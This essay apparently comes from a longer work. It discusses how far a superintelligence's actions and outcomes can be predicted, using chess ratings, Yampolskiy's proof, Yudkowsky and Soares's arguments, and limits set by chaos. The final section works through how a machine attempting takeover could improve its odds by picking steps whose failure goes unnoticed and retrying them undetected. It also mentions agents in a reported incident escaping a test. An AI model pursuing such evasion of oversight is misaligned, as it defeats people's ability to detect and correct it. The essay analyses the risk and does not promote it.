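In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asked what it means for a weak chess player like himself to believe that Kasparov is better than some ordinary grandmaster. He would guess the same next move for both players in any given position. His belief only leads him to predict that Kasparov will win. He compared this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but is confident of catching the flight.

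As an agent becomes more capable, we become less sure what it will do but more sure of the outcome. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty.

Chess ratings show how sure we can be. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, equally rated chess players each have an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to about 0.76, a 400-point lead to about 0.91, and an 800-point lead to about 0.99. The formula doesn't include openings or tactics, so someone who can't play chess could use it to forecast the winner.

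We can predict a result better than the moves that produce it. Arbital explains this with an invented opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose we are playing Deep Blue, and before each of its turns we write down how likely we think every legal move is. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. We have the same expectations about either machine's next move, but we expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move we thought unlikely, it has probably found something we missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. We can be unsure of Deep Blue's moves and still expect it to win because we can't work out everything that follows from the rules of chess, and we think Deep Blue has worked out more of it than we have.

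This reasoning requires prior evidence that the machine is competent. When a coding agent does something strange, its user often can't tell whether it has found a clever shortcut or made a mistake.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay saw nothing remarkable in this, since a person who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather. The comparison is a good one. It suggests that the outcome is predictable because the system keeps adjusting towards a target, and that we can predict it only if we know the target.

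### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offered a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's actions, even if they know its final goals. It has three steps:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
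3. But a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

A later survey, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), repeats the proof. The proof rules out perfect prediction at most. It would still allow someone to predict 999 of every 1,000 decisions correctly, and Yampolskiy accepts that people could do better than chance.

The second step is also doubtful, because predicting a decision doesn't always require being as intelligent as whoever makes it. If a superintelligence wants to answer correctly, anyone who can multiply can predict that it will say 408 when asked for 17 times 24. Arbital allows for such cases, noting that superhuman play is impossible in a very simple, closed game if people already know the best strategy.

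People can also use machines to predict machines. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says only that the designers of a superhuman chess program can't predict its exact moves "without machine aid". With a second copy of the program and the same inputs, they could see its next move without understanding it. This would be less useful with a superintelligence, since the copy might be as dangerous as the original. The copy would also need to have all the information the original had, and to run faster than the original to give people any warning.

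Hindsight can also help people understand a superintelligence's actions. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any person. Experts understood most of its moves, and many of the others after playing out a few variations. Developers might therefore recognise a machine's plan as it unfolded, even if they could never have invented it, provided it unfolded slowly enough.

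Yampolskiy also discusses the possibility that a machine could win by means people wouldn't understand even if they saw them in advance. One argument for this is that people from the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain. But much of the later group's advantage came from accumulated knowledge and tools, and a machine might have to build up its own before it could surprise people as completely.

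Some predictions about a superintelligence rest on physics and need no insight into its mind. However intelligent it is, it will not turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. Yampolskiy quotes Bostrom's view that competing superintelligences would follow economic incentives in some respects, and that we might be able to predict a good deal about the world the first one would make from the values of whoever built it. These forecasts would be of little help to a guard who needed to know what the machine would do on a given day.

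How predictable a machine is also depends on what it can affect. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, pointed out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. The novice can be confident of this because the program has no arm. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, had a way out of their test.

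### Predicting the end without the path

Critics see an inconsistency here. If nobody can foresee what a superintelligence would do, it seems nobody can know that it would kill everyone.

On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* with the example of Stockfish, a leading chess program. They couldn't predict its moves against them, but they could easily predict that it would win. Adler, a former OpenAI employee, explains in a review that the book separates "hard calls" from "easy calls". When superintelligence will arrive and how it would defeat people are hard calls, because small changes in the world could alter the answer. The end state is supposed to be an easy call, like predicting that an ice cube in a glass of water will melt even though nobody can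 track its molecules.

This answer removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that the forecast is right. Stockfish's victory is easy to predict because everyone knows it is trying to win. Yudkowsky likewise said he could predict Kasparov's result because he knew Kasparov's goals. A passenger who doesn't know where a skilled driver wants to go can predict only that the driver will get there.

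It is uncertain what goals a superintelligence would have. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't choose a trained system's goals precisely, and Adler repeats their comparison with ice cream. Evolution favoured people who liked nutritious food, which helps to explain the human taste for fat and sugar, but hardly anyone could have predicted that people would prefer the mixture frozen.

Predicting catastrophe therefore has to be more like predicting that an ice cube will melt than like predicting a chess game. The ice has no goal, and it melts because almost every arrangement of its molecules at room temperature is liquid. Similarly, if almost every goal leads to a world without people, we can expect that world without knowing the goal. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky calls this kind of forecast an "antiprediction", because it sounds startling but requires almost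 no knowledge. For example, we can confidently predict that a lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will be drawn.

But training, unlike a lottery, does not give every possible goal the same chance. The ice-cream example can even support the other side, since people's tastes are odd in detail but still recognisably tastes for food. A system trained on human writing and rewarded for helping people might likewise end up with a distorted version of the intended goal. That could still be fatal, for instance if the system valued grateful messages and found an easier way to get them than from living people. Whether it would be fatal depends on the distortion, which we can't predict just from knowing that goals are hard to control.

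Even a machine that cared almost nothing about people might spare them. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a LessWrong post, extends the paperclip argument to any truly indifferent AI, which could use the energy in living things as well as their atoms. One reader replied that the extra energy would be negligible to a civilisation that could expand into space, and that such a civilisation could protect itself from human interference with less than a trillionth of its resources. If so, even a tiny preference about whether people lived or died would outweigh those gains. This seriously weakens the claim that the end state is easy to predict, since nobody can foresee a preference that small. People might still die, because the AI might prefer them dead, or because a weaker AI might find killing most people the easiest way to win a conflict.

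The chess comparison also assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. The Effective Altruism Forum post estimates AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 and the value of an extra pawn at about 200 points. The table applies those estimates to an opponent rated 2,850, roughly the level of the best human players. It uses the traditional values of three pawns for a knight, five for a rook and nine for a queen. The results are the author's own, and they are rough because the value of a pawn varies with the players' strength.

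| AlphaZero starts without | Effective rating | AlphaZero's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,500 | 0.98 |
| A knight | 2,900 | 0.57 |
| A rook | 2,500 | 0.12 |
| Its queen | 1,700 | about 0.001 |

A superintelligence that began with no money, factories or legal rights would be like a strong chess player who starts with fewer pieces. It might be so much more intelligent than people that this disadvantage wouldn't matter, but we can't tell who would win from its lead in intelligence alone.

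A chess rating is also an average, and the higher-rated player can be weaker in unusual positions. In a story that apriiori (2025) quotes in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, a character explains that a rating gap sums up many small differences in skill, which mostly favour the same player in the positions the two usually reach. Readers of *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* discussed fortresses, defensive positions that the stronger side can't break. People can sometimes recognise fortresses when Stockfish can't, but Stockfish still beats everyone because it rarely needs to recognise them. A superintelligence could likewise have blind spots and still win, unless its opponents knew where they were.

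### What a superintelligence could not foresee

A superintelligence could also predict only so far ahead. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that the laws of physics limit any intelligence, however much computing power it has. In chaotic systems, tiny measurement errors grow until prediction fails.

Heninger (2023) calculates how far ahead a pinball's path can be predicted. Each time the ball hits one of the disks on the table, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has become as large as a disk. A person who knows the ball's position to within a millimetre can predict about two bounces, and a machine with ten million times that precision can predict only about twelve.

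*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites writers who infer from such limits that intelligence must have a ceiling. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman similarly doubt that a machine would gain much from very long-range planning.

However, limits on prediction are weak evidence of limits on power. A reader of *You can't predict a game of pinball* objected that Heninger's calculation leaves out the player. A player with quick reactions can keep the ball in play for a long time without predicting its twelfth bounce. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that nobody can forecast the weather more than about two weeks ahead, but argues that this wouldn't stop a machine from outsmarting people. A comment under *Superintelligence is not omniscience* adds that a good planner would choose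 plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

Chaos can also help someone control a system. A reader of Understanding AI quoted Gwern's remark that the instability that makes a system hard to predict also lets a small push have a large effect. To exploit this effect, a machine would have to keep measuring the system and correcting its pushes, which is difficult to do secretly or from inside a sealed computer.

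Missing information is harder to overcome. A machine can't deduce whether an engineer keeps a backup in a drawer if it has seen no relevant evidence. It may also be unable to tell whether an unguarded network connection is a mistake or a test its developers set up.

People can deliberately make their choices unpredictable. An essay in Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) points out that anyone who could predict their own actions could deliberately do something else. People can also leave a decision to chance. Suppose a person hides a coin heads or tails up and a superintelligence guesses which. It might learn the person's habits and win most rounds, but if the person tosses the coin, it will win only about half. A company could make its safety inspections similarly hard to predict by rolling dice to choose their times.

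These gaps in foresight matter most when a plan has only one chance to work. Adler explains that Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers have only one chance, because they can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work the first time on a system that could. He compares this to the Mars Polar Lander, which appears to have crashed because its engineers had not perfectly anticipated the conditions it would meet, though they could build another spacecraft and try again.

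A machine attempting a takeover might have only one chance, because people who noticed a failed attempt could shut the machine down. If its plan has 20 independent steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has about a 36 per cent chance of success. If the machine can repeat any failed step once without anyone noticing, that chance rises to about 95 per cent.

A patient machine would therefore look for steps whose failure would seem harmless or go unnoticed. How many it found would depend partly on the people overseeing it. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let its tests continue despite the warning signs, so a failed attempt had little consequence for the agents. A machine that expected its developers to replace it next month might not be able to wait for a good plan. If it tried a bad one and failed, people would get a warning that a more patient machine would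 not have given them.
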